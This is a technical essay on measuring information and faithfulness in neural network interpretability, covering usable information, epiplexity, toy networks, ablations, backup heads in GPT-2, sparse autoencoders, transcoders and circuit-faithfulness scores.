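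A representation can pass the usual checks for collapse and still be useless for its intended task. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a model that did well on two of these checks, effective rank and the accuracy of a simple classifier, but recovered none of the 14.379 bits of information available on its intended task. A keyword search of the raw text recovered 14.335 bits, and a predictor with the same architecture, trained on the same features, recovered 14.220.

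A network that keeps all the information can still organise it in different ways. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) points out that a representation can have the same entropy as the true state of the environment while mixing that state's separate factors across every coordinate. If a researcher used one coordinate as a relevance variable, its meaning would depend on how the factors happened to mix.

### When the loop is harmless

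Taken together, these results suggest three conditions under which a self-referring definition is harmless:

1. Something outside the loop anchors it and stays fixed while the procedure runs.
2. The procedure excludes both the constant and the full copy.
3. The answer is unique given the anchor, or at least stable when the procedure runs again from a different starting point.

The anchor in the first condition can be inside the network. The output of a network with frozen weights qualifies, because no choice of summary can change it. The danger of a trivial solution returns if a researcher also searches for the relevance variable. For instance, a search for the internal variable that best predicts its own next value can select a constant, which predicts itself perfectly.

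A researcher can check the second condition by comparing entropies, since H(R) should be above zero and below H(X). The output of the three-bit network passes because H(R) is 1 bit and H(X) is 3 bits. A language model's final hidden state fails because it identifies the whole prompt. A seed that looks safe can also fail after refinement, as "Is the state zero?" does on the four-state cycle, so the researcher has to check the final result.

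The third condition is the hardest to meet with learned variables. Partition refinement gives one answer for each seed, but the bottleneck iteration and self-predictive training may converge to different solutions, and features learned from different random starts can differ. It doesn't matter if two runs only name the codewords differently, but if they group the inputs differently, the grouping depends partly on the search.

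The three conditions together still don't determine which variable to use as the anchor. In the three-bit network, both the output and the unused bit C meet them, since each has 1 bit of entropy, stays fixed while the weights are frozen, and has a unique minimal sufficient statistic. A researcher who wants to know why the network gives its answers has a good reason to choose the output over C, but that reason comes from the researcher's question, not from the fixed point.

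## The view that the inequality does not bind an observer with limited computing power

The proof of saturation relies on an observer who can run the rest of the network from any full layer. In a large network, this could take billions of multiplications. Mutual information does not account for this computation, because it measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could work out.

One could therefore argue that the circularity is an artefact of Shannon's measure. Every full layer determines the output, but reading the output from an early layer may take a lot of computation, while reading it from a later layer takes very little. A measure that took this computation into account could rank the layers even if the network supplied the relevance variable.

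### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces the unlimited observer with one who can use only a stated set of predictors, the predictive family V. A predictor f takes a value x and returns f[x], a probability for each value of R. If it receives no value, it returns a default answer, f[∅].

The family V must allow the observer to ignore the input. If any predictor in V returns a given distribution for some input, V must also contain a predictor that returns that distribution whatever it receives. Logistic regression meets this condition because its weights can be zero. The condition ensures that receiving an input never makes the observer's best prediction worse.

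The V-entropy of R is the lowest average surprise, in bits, that predictors in V can reach or approach:

H_V(R|∅) = inf E[log₂ 1/f[∅](R)]

H_V(R|X) = inf E[log₂ 1/f[X](R)]

The first line is for an observer who receives nothing, and the second is for one who receives X. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X→R) = H_V(R|∅) − H_V(R|X)

The measure is never negative, and it is zero if X and R are independent. It equals mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. The arrow in the notation shows that the measure is not symmetric. Some functions h are easy to compute but hard to reverse, so X may be very useful for predicting h(X) while h(X) is nearly useless for predicting X.

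### Why processing can raise the score

Xu and colleagues illustrate their measure with messages encrypted by RSA, a standard encryption scheme. Anyone who knows the public key and has unlimited computing power can recover the original text from the encrypted one. The two texts therefore have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic of the message. But a program that classifies ordinary text can predict the topic only from the original. If X is the encrypted text, t is decryption and V is a family of such programs, then

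I_V(t(X)→R) > I_V(X→R) ≈ 0

Decryption has raised the score. To score as well on the encrypted text, the observer would need a predictor that decrypts it and then classifies the result, and V contains no such predictor.

This also shows when the score cannot rise. Suppose that for every predictor f in V, the family also contains "apply t, then f". An observer who has X can then do anything that an observer who has t(X) can do, so

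I_V(t(X)→R) ≤ I_V(X→R)

The data-processing inequality therefore holds again for any processing step that V can carry out itself.

Xu and colleagues describe usable information as violating the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues instead that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The second description is more accurate, because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and still holds for it. Researchers who measure usable information are measuring a different quantity.

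### Usable information in the three-bit network

The three-bit network can show whether this breaks the tie between full layers. Let R be its output, which is 1 if A and B differ, and let V contain logistic predictors without interaction terms. Given layer 1, such a predictor computes

z = w₀ + w₁A + w₂B + w₃C

and gives the answer 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

With C held fixed, the four combinations of A and B always satisfy

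z(0,0) + z(1,1) = z(0,1) + z(1,0)

The correct answer is 0 for the two combinations on the left and 1 for the two on the right. Accurate prediction requires low z on the left and high z on the right, but the two sums are equal. Let m be the average value of z on each side. The surprise is a convex function of z, so its average is at least log₂(1 + e^m) on the left and log₂(1 + e^(−m)) on the right. The mean of these two bounds is smallest at m = 0, where it is 1 bit. A predictor that ignores its input and answers "50%" also has an average surprise of 1 bit, so layer 1 provides no usable information about the output.

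At layer 2 the predictor can use S, which already equals the output. With z = w(S − 0.5), the average surprise is log₂(1 + e^(−w/2)). This leaves 0.82 usable bits at w = 4 and 0.99 at w = 10, and the usable information approaches 1 bit as w grows.

In the rewired network, where the output copies A, a logistic predictor can read the answer from layer 1 directly.

| Full layer | Mutual information, both networks | Usable information, original | Usable information, rewired |
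|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The layers of the original network now have different scores, even though R is the network's own output. The measure also distinguishes the two networks, so it passes the weight-independence test that mutual information failed. The score's rise from 0 to 1 reflects the original network comparing A with B, which the rewired network never does.

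However, the result depends on V. If the predictors can also use the product A × B, they can compute A + B − 2AB, which is 1 exactly when A and B differ. Layer 1 then provides 1 usable bit in both networks, and the tie returns.

Finding usable information in a variable also doesn't show that the network uses it. The duplicate D provides 1 usable bit about the output on its own, but deleting D changes nothing. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that in neural systems generally, a state can hold useful information in a usable format and still play no causal role in behaviour.

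### Measurements in trained networks

Usable information rises with depth in some trained networks. In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) trained small networks on a task from neuroscience. Each network received the proportions of colours on a checkerboard and the colour of each target, and had to choose the direction of the target matching the dominant colour. The targets' colours changed at random between trials, so the network needed the dominant colour to find the direction, but it had to report only the direction.

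In a version with ten colours and ten directions, the uncertainty about each was 3.32 bits. Kleinman and colleagues trained a separate small network to decode each quantity from each layer. After training, deeper layers provided more usable information about the direction, even though mutual information with the correct direction could not have risen from one full layer to the next. They provided less usable information about the colour, and the last layer provided almost none. The relevance variable here was the correct direction, which is external to the network, but an accurate network's own answer would almost always match it.

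In *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how language models use facts given in their prompts. Their observer was the logit lens, which applies a model's final readout to an intermediate layer. Usable information about the answer in the prompt rose through a range of layers and then levelled off or fell. In one example, the correct answer, "Google", was the top prediction at layer 26, but the model's final answer was "Apple".

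The logit lens is a single predictor that cannot ignore its input, so its scores can fall below zero. If the relevance variable were internal, such as a token sampled from the model's own output distribution, the last layer would get the highest possible score in any model, trained or not. This is because the logit lens gives that same distribution at the last layer, and no predictor does better on a token sampled from it. The scores of earlier layers would depend on the weights.

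### Epiplexity

V-information limits the observer but still needs a relevance variable. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that doesn't. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T, and select the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. At the minimum, the two terms separate two kinds of information:

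- Epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the structure that the observer can learn.
- Time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is what still looks random to the observer.

A long series of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that treats every sequence as equally likely predicts it as well as possible. A string that repeats 01 has little of either. Working computer code and pictures of animals have more epiplexity, because predicting them well takes a longer program.

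Finzi and colleagues use these quantities to resolve an apparent paradox. In Shannon's theory, a deterministic transformation cannot increase entropy:

H(f(X)) ≤ H(X)

AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone, and its network stores megabytes of learned information. The rules and the training procedure are short, so it is hard to see where this information came from.

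A simpler case is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed of k bits into n bits that look random. The entropy of the output is at most k. For observers limited to polynomial time (a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), Finzi and colleagues prove that

H_T ≥ n − 2 − nε

S_T ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant and ε is the tiny advantage that an efficient test can have in telling the output from true randomness. If a secure generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, for example, the output has at most 256 bits of entropy. An observer who cannot work out the seed would find close to a million bits of randomness and almost nothing to learn.

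Other transformations also produce structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. The dataset contained 100 million tokens.

| Rule | How training went | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
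|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reached the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | Made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

Each rule is a table with only eight entries, and in all three cases the first row determines the last. The first row would therefore have the maximum mutual information with the last row every time, just as a full layer does with a network's output. But an observer with limited computing power finds the three cases very different.

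The amount of structure an observer can find may rise or fall as its computing power grows. In another experiment with rule 54, epiplexity first rose with computing power as models learned more of the patterns that move and collide in the rows. Beyond a certain level of computing power, it suddenly dropped, probably because the models then had enough to apply the short rule step by step.

A measure like epiplexity can avoid the circle because it has no relevance variable, but this also means that it does not measure what the information is useful for. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure there is, regardless of whether that structure is relevant to any particular task.

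### Epiplexity and internal activations

Finzi and colleagues measure epiplexity on datasets, such as chess games and web text. Researchers do not yet seem to have used it to interpret the activations of a trained network. (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) also uses the word for the mutual information between an agent's internal state and the structure of its environment, but that is an ordinary Shannon quantity with an external relevance variable.)

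The closest case is a training method in *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026), which uses a fast approximation of epiplexity to train an image encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of 192 numbers. A fixed observer is scored on predicting these numbers from the picture, and training adjusts the encoder to raise that score. The encoder therefore computes the quantity on which it is scored.

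Vivekananda and colleagues prove that two representations can have identical scores even though a linear classifier can sort the pictures perfectly from one and no better than chance from the other. They also found that a more predictable representation can be less useful for classification. With one version of their training, an observer could remove 83.5% of the error in predicting the representation of new pictures, compared with 18.6% with another version. A linear classifier correctly identified 3.3% of ImageNet pictures from the more predictable representation and 7.0% from the other.

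Epiplexity could in principle be applied more directly to interpretability. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version, which is the length of the best program for predicting one variable from another. A researcher could measure it for predicting a network's output from one full layer. If the time limit allows, the program can run the remaining layers, but its length then includes a description of all their weights. Deeper layers leave fewer weights to describe, so the upper limit on conditional epiplexity falls with depth. This would separate layers that mutual information scores equally, but it would measure how complicated the remaining computation is rather than how much information the layer holds.

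### Noise and rounding as limited resolution

An observer can also read the activations with limited precision. Noise or rounding hides all but the first few decimal places of a continuous activation, so the observer gets only a finite amount of information from it.

Suppose an activation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the observer's reading adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of σ. The reading then carries

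½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²)

bits about the activation. This is 3.33 bits for σ = 0.1 and 6.64 bits for σ = 0.01. Each tenfold reduction in noise adds about 3.32 bits, without limit, so the number describes the observer as much as the network. Kleinman and colleagues give the effect of bin size on estimates as one reason for using a trained decoder instead of bins.

The score also depends on the scale of the activations. If an engineer multiplies an activation by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, the network behaves exactly as before, but the score rises as if the noise had been divided by 10.

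Full layers that would otherwise tie can score differently when the observer has limited resolution. In one variant of the three-bit network, S is |A − B| + 0.001 × A, and D remains exactly |A − B|. A third layer contains a unit that computes 1,000 × (S − D), which equals A, and this unit is the relevance variable. An observer who rounds every activation to the nearest hundredth can read A in layers 1 and 3 but not in layer 2, so the three layers score 1, 0 and 1 bits. The network can still compute A from layer 2 because it uses the digits that the observer rounds away.

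A researcher could try to set the resolution by adding as much noise as possible without changing the network's behaviour. Murphy's method of training a noisy copy of a network is similar. The noise scale is no longer arbitrary when chosen this way, but the network's output then determines both what counts as relevant and the observer's resolution.

### When the observer is the network

The same problem affects V-information. The tie between layers disappeared only because V could not carry out the network's own computation. Suppose that, for each full layer, V contains a predictor that runs the remaining layers and reports the resulting class with certainty. Its average surprise is zero at every layer, so

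H_V(R|Tₗ) = 0

If V also contains a predictor that always reports how common each class is, then H_V(R|∅) = H(R), and

I_V(Tₗ→R) = H(R)

Every full layer up to R again scores the maximum, whatever the weights.

This result follows from Xu and colleagues' definition, though they do not discuss it. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) come close to it in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. They test whether one representation can stand in for another by looking for a map between them, and they note that a layer is itself a map from its input to its output. Composing these maps leads from any full layer to the network's output. They also show that two representations can look different to an observer with simple predictors and identical to one with more flexible predictors.

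Between the two extremes, some of the scores are still fixed in advance. If V can imitate any three layers, the activations entering the last three layers, and all later activations up to the output, will score the maximum in every network of that design. Only the scores of earlier layers can depend on the weights.

This is awkward for the view because the remaining layers, which use a layer's activations when the network runs, are the most natural observer. Choosing them makes the measure faithful to the network, but it also makes the result certain in advance.

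### Choosing an observer on other grounds

In some settings, V is easy to choose. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which Alice chooses a family of classifiers and a task, and Bob then designs a representation for her to use. V is Alice's family of classifiers. Bob has to consider it because a representation can contain all the information about the labels in a form that none of her classifiers can read. Mutual information doesn't show whether they can read it, since it is the same for a simple representation and a tangled one if each can be converted into the other.

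This justification also works inside a trained network if something outside the network will read the activations. For example, an engineer who plans to attach a linear monitor to a layer has a good reason to choose linear predictors. The score then measures how well that monitor could work, but not what the layer does for the rest of the network.

Kleinman and colleagues come closer to measuring what the network itself can use. They call information usable if later layers can easily extract it, and they measure it with a separate network built from the same kinds of operations as those layers. The definition of "easily" has to exclude some decoders, because a large enough one could reproduce the later layers in full. Researchers who use probes have also long disagreed about how powerful a probe should be.

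A third, practical justification is that a limited sample gives a reliable estimate of usable information if V is not too complex, as Xu and colleagues prove. For typical families, quadrupling the sample halves the guaranteed margin of error. They also consider the measure's explicit assumptions an advantage. The need for reliable estimates is a good reason to avoid very flexible families, but it leaves many simple ones to choose from.

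Finzi and colleagues object that V limits the computation needed to run a predictor but not the computation needed to find it. For any particular RSA key, for example, there is a fast decryption program with the secret key written into it. If V contains all fast programs, it contains that one, so the encrypted messages count as fully usable by an observer who has no realistic way of finding the key. Finzi and colleagues therefore apply a single time limit to both training and prediction.

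Their objection suggests a reply to the claim that the circularity returns. The remaining layers of a network are like a secret key, which is quick to use but hard to find from examples alone. An observer with only a modest sample might fail to learn the mapping from layer 1 to the output, even if its predictors were large enough to express it. The layers would then have different scores again.

But a researcher who studies a network usually has its weights, and so already has the key. Pretending not to have it may still be useful, for example to find out how much an outsider could learn from the activations. The researcher has to choose which observer to study, because nothing in the network determines it.

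A researcher can make the choice of V less arbitrary by reporting results for a series of increasingly powerful families. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging V never raises the V-entropy, so the uncertainty about the output that remains after observing a given layer never rises along the series. The researcher can then record how powerful the observer must be before that uncertainty reaches zero. In the original three-bit network, a logistic predictor needs the product A × B to read the output from layer 1, but in the rewired network it does not. This difference is a fact about the two networks, although someone still has to decide that a predictor with the product is more powerful than one without it.

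## Whether agreement with the output shows which pathway was used

People who defend using the output as a reference treat a match with it as evidence of how a network works. Critics reply that many different computations would match the output equally well. The three-bit network is small enough that we can see how much a match proves.

### Carrying information and using it

That network copies S to its output and does not use D, a duplicate of S, but mutual information and usable information each give S and D the same score.

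An intervention does distinguish them. If a researcher replaces S with a fair coin flip, the output becomes the coin flip and agrees with the original output on only half of the inputs. Replacing D with a coin flip instead leaves the output unchanged on every input.

A and B determine both D and the output, so D carries information about the output even though it doesn't affect it. Mutual information depends only on how often values occur together, so it can't show whether D affects the output or only shares its causes. Researchers who want to know what a network uses therefore rely on ablation, removing or overwriting a component and measuring what changes.

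### Redundant parts hide each other

Now suppose the output is 1 if either S or D is 1. Because S and D are always equal, this network gives the same answers as the original, and so does a third network whose output is 1 only if both are 1. The table shows how often the output changes under different interventions.

| Intervention | Output copies S | Output is S or D | Output is S and D |
|---|---|---|---|
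| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Set S to 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Set D to 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Set both to 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Randomise S | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Randomise D | 0% | 25% | 25% |

In the "S or D" network, setting both components to zero makes the output wrong whenever A and B differ, but setting only one to zero doesn't change the output. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

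The result also depends on the replacement value. Randomising S reveals an effect that setting S to 0 hides, because the random value is sometimes 1 when both S and D should be 0. But randomising one component at a time can't distinguish "S or D" from "S and D".

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose combining two kinds of intervention. Suppose S and D are both 1 on the original input and 0 on a corrupted one. Noising starts from the original run and inserts corrupted values. In the "S or D" network, corrupting one value changes nothing, so the test misses both components. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores original values. Restoring either S or D brings the output back to 1, so this test finds both. For "S and D", noising finds both components and denoising misses them. (If the original values were 0 and the corrupted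 ones 1, the two cases would swap, so the classification depends on the choice of inputs.)

Chen and colleagues also show why a search for a small circuit leaves out connections. A circuit needs only one of the connections into each "or" step to reproduce the output, so a search that rewards small size will drop the others. A circuit can therefore have a perfect faithfulness score and still be incomplete.

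One check is to remove the whole circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. If the circuit contains S but not D, the "S or D" network still works without it, which shows that the circuit is missing something. Khadka's circuits for seven behaviours passed this check, since removing them left almost nothing of any behaviour.

Testing every combination of components would find all redundancies, but there are far too many to test. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

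### Backup heads in GPT-2

Redundancy of this kind occurs in real language models. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied three attention heads in GPT-2 small that help complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The network normally scores the right name 2.57 points above the wrong one. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

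Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact network. The two can have the same activations, the same effect on the output when removed alone, and the same derivative (the output's response to a tiny change in the component). A researcher can tell them apart by removing the primary components first and measuring

growth = effect of removing a component after the primary ones − effect of removing it from the intact network

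In the "S or D" network, setting D to zero changes none of the outputs if S is left alone, and half of them if S is already zero. In the network that copies S, setting D to zero changes no outputs in either case.

When Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by growth, the ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage, but the score fell to 0.40, so the method depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage results.

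Whether these backups belong to the pathway depends on what they do in the intact network. In the "S or D" network, D supplies the right answer as well as S, so the output is still correct if a researcher sets S to zero and holds D at its usual value. When Gong and colleagues removed the three primary heads and held the backup heads they had identified at their usual outputs, the margin fell sharply. Those heads had compensated by changing what they did, so, more than D, they resemble substitutes that step in only when the primary heads are missing.

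This work uses the network's own output as the reference throughout. The improvement comes from comparing outputs under more interventions, not from replacing the output with an external label.

### Sparse autoencoders trained to match the output

Braun and colleagues encountered the pathway problem in 2024, when they trained sparse autoencoders to preserve a network's output. Such an autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations by adding up one direction for each active feature, with each direction weighted by its feature's strength. For GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, they started with 46,080 features.

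They compared this end-to-end training with two alternatives. Local training minimises only the error in rebuilding the layer's activations. Downstream matching is end-to-end training with an added penalty for changing the activations of later layers.

The table compares three autoencoders at layer 6 that affect the network's predictions by similar amounts. The loss increase is how much each autoencoder raises the network's average prediction error, which is 3.139 without one.

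| Training | Active features per token | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream matching | 36.8 | 0.125 |

End-to-end training preserved the predictions about as well as local training did, while using fewer than half as many active features. But it left the activations of later layers much further from their original values than local training did. Braun and colleagues concluded that these activations took a different path through the network, perhaps reaching the same output by a different computation. Downstream matching brought the errors in later layers close to those of local training, but used about nine more features per token than end-to-end training alone.

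Repeating the training from a different random start produced similar features with local training and downstream matching, but quite different ones with end-to-end training alone. Many sets of features can apparently give the same output, so fixing the output didn't lead to a unique set.

The errors in later layers are only indirect evidence of a different computation, because the activations may have changed only in directions the network doesn't use. The variation between random starts is harder to dismiss, because if two runs find different features and match the output equally well, the match can't show which features the network uses.

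Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, agrees that training on the output alone makes reconstructions worse because several paths through a network can lead to the same output. Karvonen instead trains on reconstruction first and then uses both losses for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20–50% of the loss increase and, at most sparsity levels, matched or beat using both losses throughout.

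Other small corrections gave similar benefits, but combining them added little. Karvonen infers that locally trained autoencoders share a simple, easily corrected error. If so, much of the gain from end-to-end training may not require very different features. After the short fine-tuning, some scores rose and others fell on tests of whether features correspond to concepts that people had labelled, so better agreement with the output did not reliably mean better features.

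### Matching every layer is not enough

Downstream matching suggests the stronger standard of matching the activations at every layer as well as the output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes an explanation that meets this standard but still gets the network's computation wrong.

A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it models a step of computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later layers.

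The researchers built a network by hand to compute

(a differs from b) and (c differs from d)

Each input is +1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If they are the same, both are 0. The other pair works the same way, and the second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

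This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 inputs, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Features that read the original inputs predicted the final answer directly, like entries in a lookup table. In the real network, the second layer computes the answer from e, f, g and h.

Suppose both pairs differ and a researcher intervenes on the middle step by setting e, f, g and h to zero. The real network's answer changes from 1 to 0, but the transcoder's answer would stay at 1, because the features that produce it read only the original inputs.

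The training loss encourages this shortcut because it penalizes active features, but once an early feature is active, letting it contribute to later layers adds little to the loss. A longer online account of the work includes a check for the same tendency in real language models. In a cross-layer transcoder trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while transcoders that predicted one layer at a time had a roughly even spread. This is consistent with the shortcut but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows the true circuits of GPT-2.

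Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, found that even a transcoder for a single layer can invent a mechanism. The layer computes the absolute value of each input separately:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Normally the transcoder learned these two features for each input. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with the first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this example and produced its answer, whereas the real layer processes the example like any other. Memorising the example benefited the transcoder because one feature could replace three.

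Olah proposes to fix this by penalizing differences in how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in their inputs. In the real layer, changing the first input affects only the first output. The memorising feature makes three outputs depend on three inputs at once, so the penalty discourages it, and the feature disappeared when Olah added the penalty. This method again compares the two under interventions, though only very small ones. Olah describes the results as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real networks, where each neuron often helps to represent several features.

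### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Circuits seem safer than transcoders, since they consist of the network's own parts. Geng and colleagues tested whether faithfulness scores can choose between two circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they measured behaviour, which for most tasks meant how often the circuit's top answer matched the intact network's. The score misranks a pair if it favours the circuit with worse behaviour:

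behaviour(B) > behaviour(W), but faithfulness(W) > faithfulness(B)

They first made circuits by swapping some parts of known circuits for other parts, so no search method could be responsible for the results. In Greater-Than, the task about comparing years, the faithfulness score misranked 4.4% of pairs when the signals outside each circuit were replaced with signals from other prompts, and 53.4% when they were replaced with zeros. Nothing else changed between the two measurements. Choosing at random would misrank no more than half of the pairs, so the score did worse than chance with zeros. In the misranked pairs, the circuit the score favoured gave a valid year 25.5 percentage points less often than the other circuit, on average.

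Geng and colleagues then compared circuits that four automated methods had found on four tasks in pretrained models. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the score misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Most of these mistakes were small, and the favoured circuit's behaviour was worse by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. On a task with one answer per prompt, each circuit gave 300 answers (100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals), so a difference of one point is three answers. Some misrankings could therefore be due to chance.

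To find out why misranking happens, they selected 100 cases that persisted on both sets of prompts and restored some of the intact network's signals outside the circuits, leaving the circuits themselves unchanged. They tried up to 50 sets of signals in each case. In 96 cases, they found a set that reversed the ranking, and the reversal held on prompts they had not used in the search. In 60 cases, a set containing about 5% of the available groups of signals was enough. This is good evidence that the replacement signals contributed to the mistakes. Restoring signals doesn't provide a better score, because the restored signals may give a circuit information it could not have computed itself.

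For three of the four tasks in pretrained models, the measure of behaviour is also agreement with the intact network. Those results mainly show that two scores based on such agreement can differ, one using the whole output distribution and the other only the top answer. They don't measure how far either score is from an external standard. Greater-Than has an external standard, but it tests only the answer, not the mechanism that produced it.

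The study also used ten small transformers with known mechanisms from a benchmark called InterpBench. On one task, with zeros as the replacement, the altered circuits scored better on faithfulness than the known circuit in 71.7% of comparisons, even though their behaviour was worse by an average of 61.3 percentage points. Choosing a circuit by its faithfulness score can therefore mean choosing one that performs much worse than the real mechanism.

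The benchmark also shows that agreement with the output can rank other circuits above the known one. On another task, the known circuit matched 97.78% of the network's answers, while 30 circuits of the same size found by one method averaged 100%, so none of them can be the known circuit. Some may still contain its essential connections, because Geng and colleagues had to expand the known circuit from 14 connections to 177 to reproduce its behaviour in their tests. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the network's answers without recovering its mechanism.

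### A circuit that follows a different rule

The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives an example of a circuit that fits its tests but doesn't describe the network. The network's task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", to match the first of the two names. The researcher removed parts of the network 100 times, from different random starts, using only sentences in which the two names had different genders.

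At least two rules work for such sentences. One uses the gender of the first name, and the other uses the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. On those sentences, the full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Many of the 77 circuits that had done well on the original sentences gave it a probability close to zero, as the second rule would.

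The search could even find a circuit for the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 components were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for similar performance on an ordinary pronoun task. By removing parts selectively, the search could create behaviour that the network didn't have.

These searches rewarded correct answers rather than agreement with the network, so self-reference didn't cause the failure. The searches had many ways to fit a narrow set of tests.

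### Interventions can activate unused pathways

Interventions have a weakness too, because they can put a network into a state that no input produces. Setting S to 0 while D stays at 1 does this to the three-bit network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that several common interventions create unnatural states. Such states may be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but they may also activate hidden pathways that the network doesn't normally use.

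Suppose the three-bit network copies S to its output when S and D agree, and copies C when they disagree. In the intact network S and D always agree, so C never affects the output. Randomising D makes them disagree on half of the inputs, and C differs from S on half of those. The output changes on 25% of inputs, as in the "S or D" network, but here the change comes from a pathway that the intact network never uses.

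If researchers allowed only interventions that leave the network in states it could reach by itself, S and D in the three-bit network would always change together, and researchers could never discover which of them the output copies. Separating two components that always agree requires putting the network in a state it couldn't reach by itself, and the result then needs careful interpretation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this is difficult in real networks, because nobody knows which interventions produce the expected result for the right reason.

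### Requiring every combination of removals to work

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the network's output as the reference but requires agreement under many interventions. The method divides the network's weights into simple pieces, and a second network estimates which pieces are necessary for each input. Removing any combination of the others, fully or partly, should leave the output almost unchanged.

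This is stricter than removing all the supposedly unnecessary pieces at once. Suppose one piece raises an answer's score by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both together changes nothing, so that test would classify both as unnecessary. Removing either one alone changes the output, so both are necessary under the stricter rule.

The rule also prevents a method from classifying both S and D as unnecessary in the "S or D" network, because removing both destroys the behaviour, but it allows a method to keep S and discard D. Since the training also rewards using as few pieces as possible, the method might find only one of two redundant pathways.

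Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. An average token needed 205 of roughly 10,000 active pieces. They then used optimisation to search for the most damaging ways to remove the other pieces. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320.

The decomposition therefore withstands only a limited search for harmful combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance isn't necessarily desirable. They also say that reproducing the network's behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for finding its mechanisms.

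### What would settle the question

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states that if two mechanisms always give the same output in the tests, a standard based on those outputs has to treat them as equally faithful. Researchers can get past this limit by using networks whose mechanism they know, or by adding tests on which the two mechanisms differ.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders with sparse autoencoders on a model whose features are known, so the directions each method learns can be checked directly against the true ones. The transcoders' output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true directions, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.465 for sparse autoencoders. This score doesn't depend on the network's output, so a method can't do well on it merely by reproducing the network's behaviour.

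Success on such models may not carry over to ordinary ones. Geng and colleagues found that, with signals from other prompts, automated methods had a misranking rate of 8.7% on InterpBench but 18.0% on pretrained models. The tasks also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using artificial networks.

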